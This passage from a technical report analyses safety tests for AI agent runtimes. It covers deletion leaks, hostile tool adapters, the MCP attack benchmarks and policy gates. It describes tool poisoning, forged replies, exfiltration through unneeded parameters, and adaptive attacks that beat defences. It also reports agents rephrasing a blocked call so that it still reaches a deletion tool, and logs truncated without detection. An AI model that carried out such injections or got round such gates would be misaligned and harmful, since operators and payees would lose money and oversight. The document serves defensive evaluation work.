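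Even without a restore, deleting the original record may leave private data recoverable. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gives an agent a secret code, lets it write a summary that repeats the code, and then deletes the original message. A single direct question recovered the code from a small Qwen model in about two thirds of cases. The question never recovered the code in matched runs where the agent had not seen it, which rules out lucky guesses. When the runtime removed or rebuilt every summary it had recorded as based on the message, no code was recovered in the tested settings.

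Indirect evidence can also reveal deleted facts. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the sessions in which users had disclosed 456 facts. Across the systems tested, the remaining memory still held enough evidence to recover 85–99% of them. Yet with one type of memory, assistants answered only 57–60% of questions correctly after the deletion, down from 91–95%. A test that only questions the agent will therefore underestimate what someone with access to the stored files could learn.

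A runtime can make old copies of a deleted record unreadable, including those in checkpoints, by encrypting each record with its own key and destroying that key when someone requests deletion. Summaries that draw on the record must become unreadable too. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 35 of 35 secrets after ordinary deletion, 22 when each record had its own key, and none when each summary's key also depended on the keys of its sources. With this last method, deleting one record makes every summary based on it unreadable, so the agent loses the other facts in a summary until it writes a new one.

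This protection fails if the checkpoint also contains the old keys, because a restore would bring back both the encrypted number and the key to read it. The keys must be kept outside the recovery boundary, like the payment service's list of used approvals. A simpler runtime could keep a list of deletions outside the boundary and reapply them after every restore, before the agent resumes.

To test either design, the tester can extend the restore test for deleted contact details. The tester plants a unique phone number and lets the agent summarise it before the checkpoint. After the restore, the tester searches the stored data, asks the agent for the number, and gives it a task where the number would be useful. A second agent that never received the number serves as the control. The tester also checks that the restored agent can still pay the supplier's open invoices, because a runtime that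 deleted the whole supplier file would pass the privacy check but leave the supplier unpaid.

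## Tests with hostile adapters

Most of the failures described so far happened without an attacker. Someone who controls an adapter can cause the same failures on purpose, because the adapter supplies text that the model reads and receives data that the agent sends. A tester first has to decide which kind of hostile adapter to simulate.

| | Faulty adapter | Malicious adapter | Honest adapter that relays hostile content |
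|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A bug makes the currency adapter return last week's exchange rate | The currency adapter's author built it to collect suppliers' account numbers | The email adapter correctly delivers a message from a fraudster who poses as the paper merchant |
| Who intends the harm | Nobody | The adapter's author, or someone who has taken it over | The sender of the message |
| What the attacker controls | Nothing | Everything the adapter sends and receives | One piece of text among many |
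| Effect of removing the adapter | The problem is gone | The problem is gone | The agent can no longer read email |

An attacker can choose which invoice to target and when, and can repeat whatever works, whereas a bug affects invoices regardless of their value. A weakness that would spoil one payment in 10,000 by accident can therefore cost a company far more once someone knows how to trigger it. An attack may also look like an ordinary fault. The hostile receipt service, for example, caused a rollback and a second payment just by returning an error.

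A threat model describes what an attacker wants and controls. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker runs an MCP server and can offer it on a platform where developers look for tools. The attacker controls every tool on that server but can't change the model or the user's requests. In one type of attack, the attacker instead plants text in a document that an honest tool later retrieves.

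### Where an adapter can act

When a runtime connects to an MCP server, it receives each tool's name, description and parameters, and it puts the names and descriptions into the model's context. An instruction hidden in a description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool, which security researchers call tool poisoning. For example, the description of a harmless-looking calendar tool could contain a false rule about payments. The agent would then misuse the bank's own payment tool, and a log of calls to the calendar tool would contain no trace of the attack. An attacker can also lead the agent to pick the wrong tool by exaggerating a tool's quality in its description or by imitating the name of a trusted tool.

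A tool's parameters determine what data the model sends. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currencies, but if it also has a field for the supplier's account number, a cooperative model may fill it in.

The third place a hostile adapter can attack is its reply. It may disguise the reply as a message from the user, report a made-up error that supposedly requires some other action, or refer the agent to a second hostile tool. Text that an honest adapter relays reaches the model the same way.

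Finally, an adapter can change after the company has approved it. The company may review the currency converter in March and find nothing wrong, but the converter's author may rewrite its description in April. To test for this, a tester has to approve one version, alter it, and check whether the runtime detects the change and asks for approval again. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes such changes among its 20 attack types.

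### Scoring attacks and completed work

Zhang, Li and colleagues use three scores:

- attack success rate (ASR) = successful attacks / all attempted attacks
- performance under attack (PUA) = user tasks completed under attack / all user tasks attempted
- net resilient performance (NRP) = PUA × (1 − ASR)

As with leaks, separate averages don't show how often the agent completes its task and the attack also fails. NRP equals that share only if the two outcomes are independent. Suppose the invoice agent completes its task in 80 of 100 attacked runs, and the attacker succeeds in 40. NRP is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The actual share is 60% if the attacker succeeds in all 20 runs where the agent fails its task, and 40% if the attacker succeeds only in runs where the agent completes it.

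In *MCP Security Bench*, GPT-5 has a performance under attack (PUA) of 84.3%, an attack success rate (ASR) of 37.2% and a net resilient performance (NRP) of 53.0%. If PUA and ASR cover the same runs, GPT-5 completed the task and resisted the attack in between 47% and 63% of them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with a PUA of 86.4% and an ASR of 60.9%, the range is 25% to 39%. GPT-5 ranks higher wherever the true values fall in these ranges, but two models with closer scores could rank in either order.

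The combined score also gives an unfinished task and a successful attack the same weight. An agent that completes every task but falls for half of the attacks scores 50%, as does one that completes half of its tasks and falls for none. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices would lose much less money with the second agent.

In this benchmark, PUA can count a user task as completed even when the agent gave a tool the wrong inputs, because the oracle for user tasks checks only whether the agent called the required tools. An agent that called the payment tool with the fraudster's account number would pass. The oracle for attacks instead examines the test environment, for instance to see whether a protected file has changed.

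Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested a defence, a classifier trained to detect risky tool use. Averaged over ten models, it lowered the ASR from 40.4% to 28.7% and the PUA from 56.5% to 48.9%, so the combined score barely rose, from 33.7% to 34.9%. For GPT-5, the combined score fell from 53.0% to 46.7% because the classifier reduced completed tasks by 14 percentage points and successful attacks by only 4 points.

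### What the MCP benchmarks found

The three main benchmarks differ in their targets and their criteria for success. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tool poisoning.

| | *MCPTox* | *MCP Security Bench* | *MCP-SafetyBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 1,348 | 2,000 | 245 |
| Tools or tasks | 353 tools from 45 real servers | 65 tasks, 304 honest tools and 405 attack tools | Tasks in five fields, such as financial analysis and web search |
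| Where the attacker acts | Tool descriptions | Names, descriptions, parameters, replies and retrieved documents | The server, the runtime or the user's input |
| What counts as success | The model proposes the call that the attacker wants | The test environment shows the result that the attacker wants | A detector finds the attack's result in the record of the run |
| Highest average ASR | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 60.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 48.2% (o4-mini) |

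(The introduction to *MCP Security Bench* gives a peak of 75.83% for nine models. The paper's current table covers ten models and doesn't contain that figure.)

The rates in the bottom row have different bases, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The 2025 preprint of *MCPTox* divides successful attacks by valid outputs, leaving out runs with unusable output. If 40 of 100 attempts gave unusable output and 30 led to the malicious call, this method would give a rate of 50%, compared with 30% over all attempts. The preprint also counts an attack as failed if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself instead of misusing a legitimate one, though a company would be unlikely to consider that a good outcome. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures for models that refused at least once.

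Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the model carried on with the user's request as if the poisoned description weren't there. The most effective attacks changed one parameter, such as the recipient of an email, but not the choice of tool. They succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, while the two kinds that made the agent take an unrelated action succeeded in 36.7% and 26.7%. Parameter changes are a particular worry for an invoice agent, because a payment to the wrong account looks almost the same as a correct one.

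*MCP Security Bench* shows how much depends on the place of attack.

| Attack | Average ASR of ten models | ASR of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Parameter that the tool doesn't need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| Reply that poses as a message from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| Reply with an invented error | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| Hostile text in a document that an honest tool retrieves | 20.0% | 30.0% |

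GPT-5 almost never obeyed a hostile reply but almost always filled in an unnecessary parameter, so its average of 37.2% over all twelve attack types is far from its rate for either. The high rate for parameters may also be less serious than it sounds, since the unnecessary parameter in the paper's example is for the name of the language model. A field for an account number would better test whether agents give away sensitive data. The rates for retrieved documents are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per model.

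*MCP-SafetyBench* has longer tasks, and Zong and colleagues label every run twice, once for whether the user's goal was met and once for whether the attacker's was. Attack success rates ranged from 29.8% to 48.2% across the 13 models, which completed only 9% to 21% of their tasks under attack. Attacks on the host, the software that runs the agent, succeeded most often, at an average rate of 81.9%. One of them, which forges identity information, succeeded every time against all 13 models. But an attacker who can rewrite messages inside the host has already broken into the runtime, so these results are weak evidence about hostile adapters. About three quarters of the benchmark's cases involve a hostile server. Among these, tool descriptions that redirect the agent to another tool worked in 70.6% of cases, while the other forms of tool poisoning worked in only 19.1% on average.

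### Whether stronger models are easier to attack

On all three benchmarks, more capable models tend to be more susceptible to attacks. The usual explanation is that they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

The published numbers give this some support. Across the ten models in *MCP Security Bench*, the correlation between PUA and ASR works out at 0.81. Zong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.57 between completing tasks and resisting attacks across 13 models. That correlation is only just distinguishable from chance, and either measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

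Both calculations measure capability by the tasks that a model completes while under attack. Carrying out an attacker's task also takes skill with tools, so a model that can't use the payment tool will fail to pay a fraudster as well as a merchant. Its low attack success rate comes from this lack of skill and could rise if the model improves.

To check for this, AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended agent tasks, gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as a legitimate user request and counts how many the agent can achieve. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two models without any added defence.

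| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks completed without an attack | 27 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Attacker's goals achieved as legitimate requests | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Successful attacks | 282 of 560 (50.4%) | 180 of 560 (32.1%) |

The newer Qwen model completed many more tasks, was about equally able to do what the attacker wanted, and fell for far fewer attacks. This shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more susceptible, though two models from different developers are too few to establish a trend.

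The older results also contain exceptions to the claim. In *MCP Security Bench*, GPT-5 completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, with a much lower attack success rate. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, GPT-4o completed the fewest tasks and was still easier to attack than GPT-5. In the *MCPTox* preprint, turning on reasoning in the smallest Qwen3 model raised its attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%, which fits the claim. The results fit much less well when the models are compared by size. With reasoning on, the rates for the four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

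A company therefore can't assume that a more capable agent is either more or less resistant. It also shouldn't rely on the rates from the three MCP benchmarks to judge today's agents, because the models tested date from the summer of 2025 or earlier.

### Attacks that respond to the defence

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were poor. Wang, Gao and colleagues took hostile instructions that an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, places in tools' replies and put them in tool descriptions instead. Against the smallest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode, these attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases, while attacks written for tool descriptions succeeded in 41.8%.

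A defence can block good static attacks without stopping an attacker who studies it. If the runtime rejects account numbers that arrive by email, an attacker may try to have the supplier's record changed before sending an invoice. *AGATE* (2026) cites a study of this problem, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini. According to the study's subtitle, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection, which means hostile instructions in text that a model reads.

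*Evolution Under Fire* automates both attack and defense. Wang, Liu and colleagues keep the model, tasks and tools fixed while a search program rewrites the software around the model. They call this software a harness, and it corresponds closely to a runtime. The search has three stages.

1. A GPT-5 agent diagnoses the failures of one runtime, and another writes an improved version. The team tests each version on AgentDyn and builds further only on those that keep at least 80% of the original's successes on useful work.
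2. Two other GPT-5 agents look for cases that a good runtime has handled safely, and rewrite the hostile text until an attack gets through. The team keeps an attack only if the agent also completes the user's task.
3. The search for better runtimes continues, now with the new attacks as additional tests.

The team ran this search with GPT-4o-mini and then used the resulting runtimes unchanged with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows one evolved runtime alongside three other configurations. The last column covers 82 of the attacks from the second stage.

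| Configuration | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under benchmark attack | Successful benchmark attacks | Successful attacks from the adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original runtime | 41 of 60 | 341 of 560 | 180 of 560 | 58 of 82 |
| Evolved runtime | 39 of 60 | 355 of 560 | 5 of 560 | 15 of 82 |
| ROPE | 27 of 60 | 258 of 560 | 25 of 560 | 3 of 82 |
| Tool filter | 1 of 60 | 17 of 560 | 0 of 560 | 2 of 82 |

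Static attacks succeeded against the evolved runtime 0.9% of the time, and adaptive attacks 18.3% of the time (15 of 82). The adaptive figure does not estimate how often a new adaptive attack would succeed, because the test used only attacks that had already succeeded against some runtime with GPT-4o-mini. The search found 101 distinct attacks of this kind, and 82 of them had also left the user's task intact.

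Other features of the experiment push the rate down. The team used the same 82 attacks in the third stage, to find runtimes that resist them, and says that the set is not a held-out test. Nobody then adapted the attacks to the evolved runtime with the Qwen model. The team simply replayed them, so for this runtime they were static attacks. The 5 of 560 is not an independent result either, because the benchmark attacks guided the search from the beginning. (They also overlap heavily, since they combine 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals.)

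Comparisons within a column are safer. The evolved runtime reduced successful attacks by 97% on the benchmark and by 74% on the adaptive set, so its protection only partly carried over. ROPE, which accepts sensitive values such as an account number only from trusted sources, let through more benchmark attacks than the evolved runtime but fewer adaptive ones. This reversal may be partly due to how the adaptive attacks were selected, because the search had developed them against its own runtimes and not against ROPE.

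The tool filter stopped all 560 benchmark attacks, but the agent completed only 3% of its tasks. Before the agent starts work, the filter reads the user's request and chooses the tools that the agent may use. AgentDyn's tasks often depend on information that appears later, so the filter regularly left out a tool that the agent needed. Two attacks from the adaptive set still got past the filter.

(The team reproduced the rival defences itself. One of them, Progent, let through 510 of the 560 attacks with the Qwen model, nearly three times as many as no defence at all, so that result at least may reflect a problem with the reproduction.)

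Wang and colleagues also tested whether the adaptive attacks improved the search. Among runtimes at least as useful as their chosen one, the best found with these attacks let through 17 of 560 benchmark attacks (3.0%) with GPT-4o-mini, while the best from an equally long search without them let through 146. A third search, which used the same number of attacks generated by fixed rules, also reached 3.0%, but with less useful work. The comparison rests on one search of each kind, so it is better evidence that extra attacks help than that they have to be adaptive.

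To measure an adaptive success rate, a tester would freeze the runtime, take new tasks, and give the attacker a fixed number of attempts at each. The rate would be the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds. It means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts at a task would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

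### Resisting an instruction and blocking an action

A hostile instruction leads to a wrong payment only if the model proposes the payment and the runtime carries it out. The attack success rate for the same agent can differ widely depending on which of these steps a test counts. Suppose the invoice agent faces 100 attacks, the model proposes the fraudulent payment in 40, and the runtime blocks 35 of those. The attack success rate is 40% if the test counts proposals, as *MCPTox* does, and 5% if it counts payments.

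Whether a model resists an attack depends on wording, but asking it to be careful doesn't help much on average. When Zong and colleagues added a safety warning to the user's request, the average attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning lowered the success rate of attacks that run harmful code by 21.5 percentage points but raised that of tools that imitate trusted names by 9.4 points.

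The runtime also affects whether an attack succeeds. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 attack types on three MCP platforms, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the code editor Cursor. Some attacks worked on all three, but the success of server-side attacks varied considerably with the platform and the model.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that works entirely in the runtime and examines each proposed call before the runtime carries it out. The gate uses fixed rules and no language model, so persuasive text can't change its decision. It makes three main checks.

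1. It checks whether the operator has allowed the tool, or whether the host application has recorded an approval for this exact call. If an email claims that finance has approved a payment, the claim counts for nothing.
2. It checks whether the call would carry text from a recorded source, such as a file the agent has read, to a destination that the operator's policy doesn't allow.
3. It compares the call with a short list of known dangerous commands.

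An approval covers a call only with the exact arguments that were approved. If the clerk approves €1,840 to the paper merchant's account and a hostile adapter gets the agent to change the account number, the gate requires a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. These defaults would be too permissive for an invoice, but the gate also records recent effects and requires a new approval when a call repeats one.

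In the AGATE experiments, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash without the gate carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs where the text made the attack fairly apparent, and refused in 24. In another set of scenarios that presented the attack as routine work, it carried out the attack in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. The two sets contain different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

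In one scenario with the gate, a forged note in the agent's memory claimed that the user had permanently approved certain refunds. The operator had allowed no tools in advance, and the gate denied a call to the refund tool, a decision that did not depend on how the model interpreted the note.

In another scenario, the gate blocked a call related to deleting emails because its content matched a recorded source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and its next call reached the deletion tool, a dummy that deleted nothing. Content matching recognises copied text, but an agent can rephrase text without instructions from an attacker. Exact approvals don't have this weakness, but they protect only the calls for which the operator requires them.

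Zhang, Cheng and colleagues don't report how much the gate reduces successful attacks, and they warn against using their counts from two platforms to measure its benefit. In 12 business scenarios, calls that matched the attack's tool and recipient occurred in 2 scenarios on a platform where the gate could block them and in all 12 on a platform where it only recorded them. But the platforms also differed in other ways, and in those rounds the instruction that carried the scenario's content reached only the second platform. In addition, one of the two matches on the first platform was a legitimate message.

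The number of blocked calls is an unreliable measure of how well a gate protects a system, because it can fall when the policy gets stricter. The gate issued 28 denials when the operator allowed 22 tools and 19 when the operator allowed none. A stricter policy can stop a task at its first step, which leaves the agent fewer chances to make calls that the gate would deny.

The gate also denied at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five concerned text that the agent had reused legitimately, and two came from mistaken matches on file names. The paper doesn't report how many tasks failed as a result, and an agent may recover from a denial by trying another approach.

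A tester could settle the question for the invoice agent by running the same attacks on one platform with the gate on and off, and counting proposals, blocked calls and payments separately. Scripted proposals for fraudulent payments would test the gate even if the current model resists every attack, which is useful because the company may later replace the model. As with the real and corrupted bank balances, each attack also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a real supplier announcing a new account number and confirming it through a channel the operator trusts.

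## When a pass is a valid result

Suppose a tester runs fifty attacks on the invoice agent and no money reaches the fraudster. The runtime may have blocked fifty fraudulent payments. But the tester would see the same result if the hostile adapter had never connected, if the money had left through a second bank account that nobody checked, or if the agent had stopped paying anyone. A pass is good evidence that a safeguard works only under five conditions:

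1. The stressor occurred.
2. The oracle doesn't rely on the runtime's own records.
3. The suite fails when the tester removes the safeguard.
4. Legitimate actions still succeed.
5. Nobody fitted the cases or the expected results to the implementation.

### A suite with a perfect score

Zhang's scripted suite for the Agent libOS runtime shows why a score alone isn't enough. All 33 tasks were safe, with 0 unauthorised effects out of 119 and 0 false denials (allowed actions that the runtime blocks) out of 119. Zhang warns that these values "do not estimate open-world agent risk", because they describe only the tasks and effects in the suite.

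Zhang also ran the same task plans with three much simpler baselines, and with three versions of the runtime that each lacked one safeguard.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Safe tasks | Unauthorised effects | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: direct tool calls | 30 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Baseline: confirmation before calls | 31 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
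| Baseline: fixed categories of allowed tools | 24 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Full runtime | 33 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| No approval check at the point of action | 32 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| No separation between agents' memories | 33 of 33 | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| No limit on the permissions of copied agents | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

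For the full runtime, the rates of unauthorised effects and false denials have the same denominator of 119. Zhang divides unauthorised effects by all effects that took place, and false denials by all allowed actions with a known outcome. These totals match because every effect that took place was allowed and every allowed action took place. Neither total includes the forbidden actions that the runtime blocked.

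The baselines give a better idea of how often the suite challenged the runtime. Each of them let 20 unauthorised effects through and kept only 13 tasks safe, which suggests that about 20 tasks contain a forbidden action. The other tasks mainly test whether the runtime leaves legitimate work alone. (The test program simulated effects that a baseline couldn't carry out itself, and Zhang does not treat the baselines as a measure of how secure other products are.)

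### Checking that the stressor occurred

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway between agents and a company's systems. A trusted service issues a signed permission for one exact action, and the gateway accepts each permission only once. The paper's twelve boundary tests use a scripted agent and count each stage separately, including permissions issued, permissions used, requests that reach the target and changes the target makes.

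In one test, the agent had permission to take one server out of service but named a different server in its request. The target made no change. The result would have been the same if the gateway had rejected the request because it found no permission at all, and the test would then not have checked whether the gateway compares the request with the permission. The counts rule this out because they show that one permission was issued and none was used.

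He and Yu also set up their tests to fail if a required component is missing. Many test programs skip such tests instead, and a skipped test is easy to mistake for a pass in a summary. Zhang likewise treats a result as invalid, rather than counting it as zero violations, if the outcome of an action is unknown.

A larger total can also hide how little a suite ran. Besides the 33 tasks, Zhang reports passes in 3 of 3 practical scenarios that called real tools on a local service, and in 80 of 80 that only modelled the design. Zhang rightly keeps these scores separate, since 80 of the combined 83 passes would come from scenarios that never called a tool. Xu's original trials with lost replies failed the condition more directly, because nothing confirmed that the test program had dropped the replies.

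The scripts in Microsoft's *Tutorial* on chaos testing for AI agents test a policy evaluator, the part of a runtime that allows or denies each call, but the faults they simulate never reach it. One script pauses to imitate a slow tool and then passes the tool's name to the evaluator. Another gets the evaluator's decision and then simulates an error. The evaluator's decisions would therefore be the same without any faults.

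### An oracle outside the runtime

The last step in Microsoft's tutorial is to count the lines that contain "denied" and "allowed" in the runtime's audit log, but none of its scripts sets up this log. If the file doesn't exist, the command prints an error message and a count of 0, which a careless reader could mistake for a result. Even a complete log wouldn't let a tester distinguish important cases.

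| What happened to the invoice agent | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| The runtime denied a fraudulent payment, and the bank made no payment | A denial |
| The runtime denied a fraudulent payment, but the request still reached the bank | A denial |
| The runtime denied an honest payment | A denial |
| The agent found the bank password and paid without using the runtime | Nothing |
| Someone deleted the latest entries | Fewer denials |

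The second row is a realistic case. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a program that checks each action proposed by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and records its decision before returning it. During testing, Zhou found that a logging tool could break this protection by holding back CATP's output until CATP had finished. Codex then missed the denial, although CATP had already written it to the log.

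Zhou's eight tests with the real coding agents therefore check the disk. A script replaced the model and asked each agent to create a file, either directly or with a command. Afterwards, the file was present only when the policy allowed the action. The tests confirmed that the agent had passed the request to CATP, so they also meet the condition about the stressor.

CATP links its log entries so that changing one later breaks the chain, but the links don't reveal whether entries have been removed from the end. Zhou cut a 600-entry log to 550 entries and to 350, and CATP's own check accepted both. An auditor who kept a fingerprint of the first 400 entries elsewhere could detect the cut to 350, but not the cut to 550.

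He and Yu sent three requests straight to the target to check whether an agent can bypass the gateway. The target rejected them because they lacked the right credentials. These tests cover only three routes, so a company would still have to find every other program and password that can change the same system.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, use tool records as evidence without relying on the agent's own account. They give each test run its own copies of services such as email, payments and code hosting. A gateway between the agent and its tools records every call, the tool's real reply and the reply that the agent received, which the test may have altered. A short program written for each case then decides whether a violation took place, using the best evidence available:

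1. the final state of the services, such as a transfer in the payment system
2. the recorded tool calls, if the state can't settle the question
3. the agent's reply, if the text itself is the violation, for example because it reveals a password

Tool calls come second because a call shows what the agent requested, not whether the request took effect. For the invoice agent, the program would first check the bank's ledger for the fraudulent payment. It would ignore any claim by the agent that it had refused to pay.

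Feng and colleagues use a language model as the attacker. When it reports that its attack failed, they record the run as safe without running the checking program, so a successful attack that the model wrongly reports as a failure counts as a pass. This can't have changed their averages much, because attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker controlled only the user's messages and in 93.9% when it could also alter tool replies. But if an agent resisted most attacks, most of its passes would depend on the attacker's unchecked reports.

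### Removing the safeguard

A removal test, like Xu's ablations, removes one safeguard and reruns the suite. If the suite still passes, the earlier pass was not evidence that the safeguard works.

Two of Zhang's three removals caused safety failures. Removing the separation between agents' memories led to 2 unauthorised effects, and removing the limit on copied agents' permissions led to 1. The suite can therefore detect the loss of either safeguard, though only through one or two effects.

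Removing the approval check led to no unauthorised effects in any of the 33 tasks, though the runtime completed one task fewer. Since Zhang's runtime requires several conditions for every action, other checks may have blocked everything that the approval check would have caught. Such overlap protects a company, but it also means that the runtime could get a perfect safety score with a broken approval check. To test that check, Zhang would need a task in which lack of approval is the only reason to block an action. For example, the invoice agent could propose a payment that is within its permissions, task limits and budget but that the clerk has refused.

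Microsoft's tutorial has the same weakness in a simpler form. Its policy has a rule against deleting files. One script requests 15 searches, 5 calculations and 3 deletions, and the tutorial expects the evaluator to deny the deletions. But the policy also denies every tool it doesn't list and allows only 20 calls in total. The deletions are calls 21 to 23, so if the evaluator applies the policy as described, it will deny them even without the rule. Another script adds a second policy that permits deletion at a lower priority, so the rule should make a difference there.

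Zhou's main suite went through a removal test by accident. CATP issues signed receipts for its decisions, and an auditor can later compare a receipt with the log. In version 0.7.5, the comparison left out five fields, so it could accept a receipt whose stated decision contradicted the log. Zhou found this with 13 extra tests, most of which used receipts with valid signatures and some inconsistency in the evidence. Version 0.7.5 gave the right answer in 8 of them, and the corrected version 0.7.6 in all 13. (Zhou signed the receipts with a test key, so the gap doesn't mean that an outsider could forge one.)

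Both versions passed all 29 scenarios in the main suite. The suite included a receipt altered after signing, which the signature check catches, but no receipt that was already inconsistent when it was signed. From these results alone, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the repaired version.

### Legitimate actions must still succeed

The call-limit script in Microsoft's tutorial makes 30 requests and reports success if the evaluator allows no more than 20. An evaluator that denied all 30 would pass. A better rule would require exactly 20 allowed calls followed by 10 denials.

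Zhang counts false denials, so a runtime can't earn a valid pass just by blocking actions. The baseline with fixed categories denied 15 of 24 allowed actions and still let through the same 20 unauthorised effects as the other baselines, which shows that blocking a lot doesn't guarantee safety.

In He and Yu's suite, three of the twelve tests require exactly one change at the target, so a gateway that refused everything would fail them. In one, 32 copies of a request arrive at once, and the gateway has to let one through and refuse the other 31. In another, the target makes the change but returns an error, and the gateway has to treat the outcome as unknown and refuse a second attempt.

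Feng and colleagues run a harmless version of every attack case. Agents completed 70.5% of these on average, and one framework, OpenClaw, completed only 58.0%. The attack success rate with hostile user messages was about 20 percentage points higher than the average completion rate for harmless tasks, and Feng and colleagues attribute this gap to their adaptive attacker. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the attack success rate is the share of runs with a safety violation, while the completion rate is the share of harmless tasks that the agent finishes. To measure the effect of adaptation, they would have to compare adaptive attacks with fixed attacks on the same goals.

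### Where the expected results come from

The value of a conformance suite depends on where its expected results come from. A tester can take them from a published specification, the user's needs, or the code itself.

Zhou's score of 29 out of 29 means that all 29 scenarios matched their expected results. In 19 of them, CATP had to block an action or reject bad evidence. Nine checked that valid input still worked or that 20 simultaneous requests left a complete log. In the remaining scenario, someone deletes the newest log entries, and the expected result is that CATP's check accepts the shortened log. Including this known weakness is useful because the test will fail if the behaviour changes, but it also means that one of the 29 passes is a case where CATP doesn't detect tampering.

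He and Yu's suite also includes a case where the expected result is harmful. They set a deliberately permissive policy and requested an undesirable action, which the gateway carried out. The test shows that the gateway enforces a policy without checking whether the policy is sound.

For another 18 cases, Zhou worked out the expected results from CATP's source code before running the tests, and all 18 matched. In one, CATP allowed Claude Code to run a destructive command written as a list of separate words. This gap does no harm at present because Claude Code sends its commands as ordinary text in practice. In another, CATP allowed Codex to write a file to a folder protected by the policy. Tests of this kind can show that the code behaves differently from how its author reads it, but not that the intended behaviour is unsafe.

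Conformance can also refer to very different things. He and Yu distinguish three levels, which would apply to the invoice agent as follows:

- **Records:** the runtime produces payment requests with the right format and signature.
- **Enforcement:** the running gateway keeps the bank password from the agent and accepts each permission only once.
- **Deployment:** the company has closed every other route to the bank account and knows how the real bank handles uncertain payments.

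Their own tests cover part of the first two levels, with an imitation target on a single computer.

Repeated repairs can fit a runtime to a suite even if the suite's expectations are sound. A developer who fixes each failure until all cases pass will end up with a perfect score, however many faults remain elsewhere. Zhang used the suite as a release gate, so a released version would normally score 33 of 33. Other rules make selective reporting harder: each result belongs to one exact version of the code, a correction during testing invalidates the affected results, and failed runs stay on record. The paper reports one failed preliminary check. But the tasks and the runtime come from the same project. Better evidence would come from an outsider who wrote new cases from the documentation and ran them once, before the developer had seen them.

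### How much a suite covers

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a test suite includes, so someone has to list those situations first. Zhang matches 149 runtime rules to tests in a collection of 8,903. This mapping shows that each rule has a test, but not that the test ran or would detect a violation. Zhang records test runs separately.

Feng and colleagues used about 800 papers to list 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, which can be combined in 286,440 ways. They sampled ten environments for each pairing of a risk with an attack method, and had 39,078 goals left after removing unsuitable and duplicate ones. They turned 1,600 of these into executable cases, equal to about 0.6% of all combinations. Each case contains one risk and one method, so the suite includes at most 1,600 of the 9,548 possible pairings, or 17%. The published tables look much fuller because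 they sort the cases into 8 groups of risks and 10 groups of environments, and all 80 combinations contain results.

Testing faults, rollback, privacy and hostile adapters separately leaves their combinations untested. Suppose the company lists 10 faults, 5 points at which to restore a checkpoint, 12 adapter attacks and 6 places where private data could leak. The tester can search all 6 places after every run, so checking for leaks requires no extra runs.

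| Approach | Runs | Pairs of stressors covered | Sets of three covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stressor alone | 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 | 0 of 230 | 0 of 600 |
| Every pair at least once | 120 | 230 of 230 | 120 of 600 |
| Every combination | 10 × 5 × 12 = 600 | 230 of 230 | 600 of 600 |

The 10 faults, 5 restore points and 12 attacks form 230 pairs (10 × 5 + 10 × 12 + 5 × 12). Covering them takes at least 120 runs, since each fault has to be tested with each attack, and the pairs that involve restore points can fit into the same runs. Testing every combination of the three takes 600 runs and 3,600 searches for private data. Testing each combination with the fault both before and after the restore doubles the runs to 1,200.

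Zhang's workflows used an average of about 321,000 input tokens per run. At that rate, running all 600 combinations ten times each with a live model would take about 1.9 billion input tokens, and covering only the pairs would take about 385 million. A company could run every combination with scripted proposals and use the live model only for the pairs that involve a payment.

A runtime can pass each test separately and still fail when the tests are combined. For example, the invoice runtime might keep its list of completed payments outside the recovery boundary but store its notes about doubtful payments inside it.

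- **Lost reply only:** the runtime notes that the payment is in doubt, asks the bank and finds that the merchant has its money. The bank pays once.
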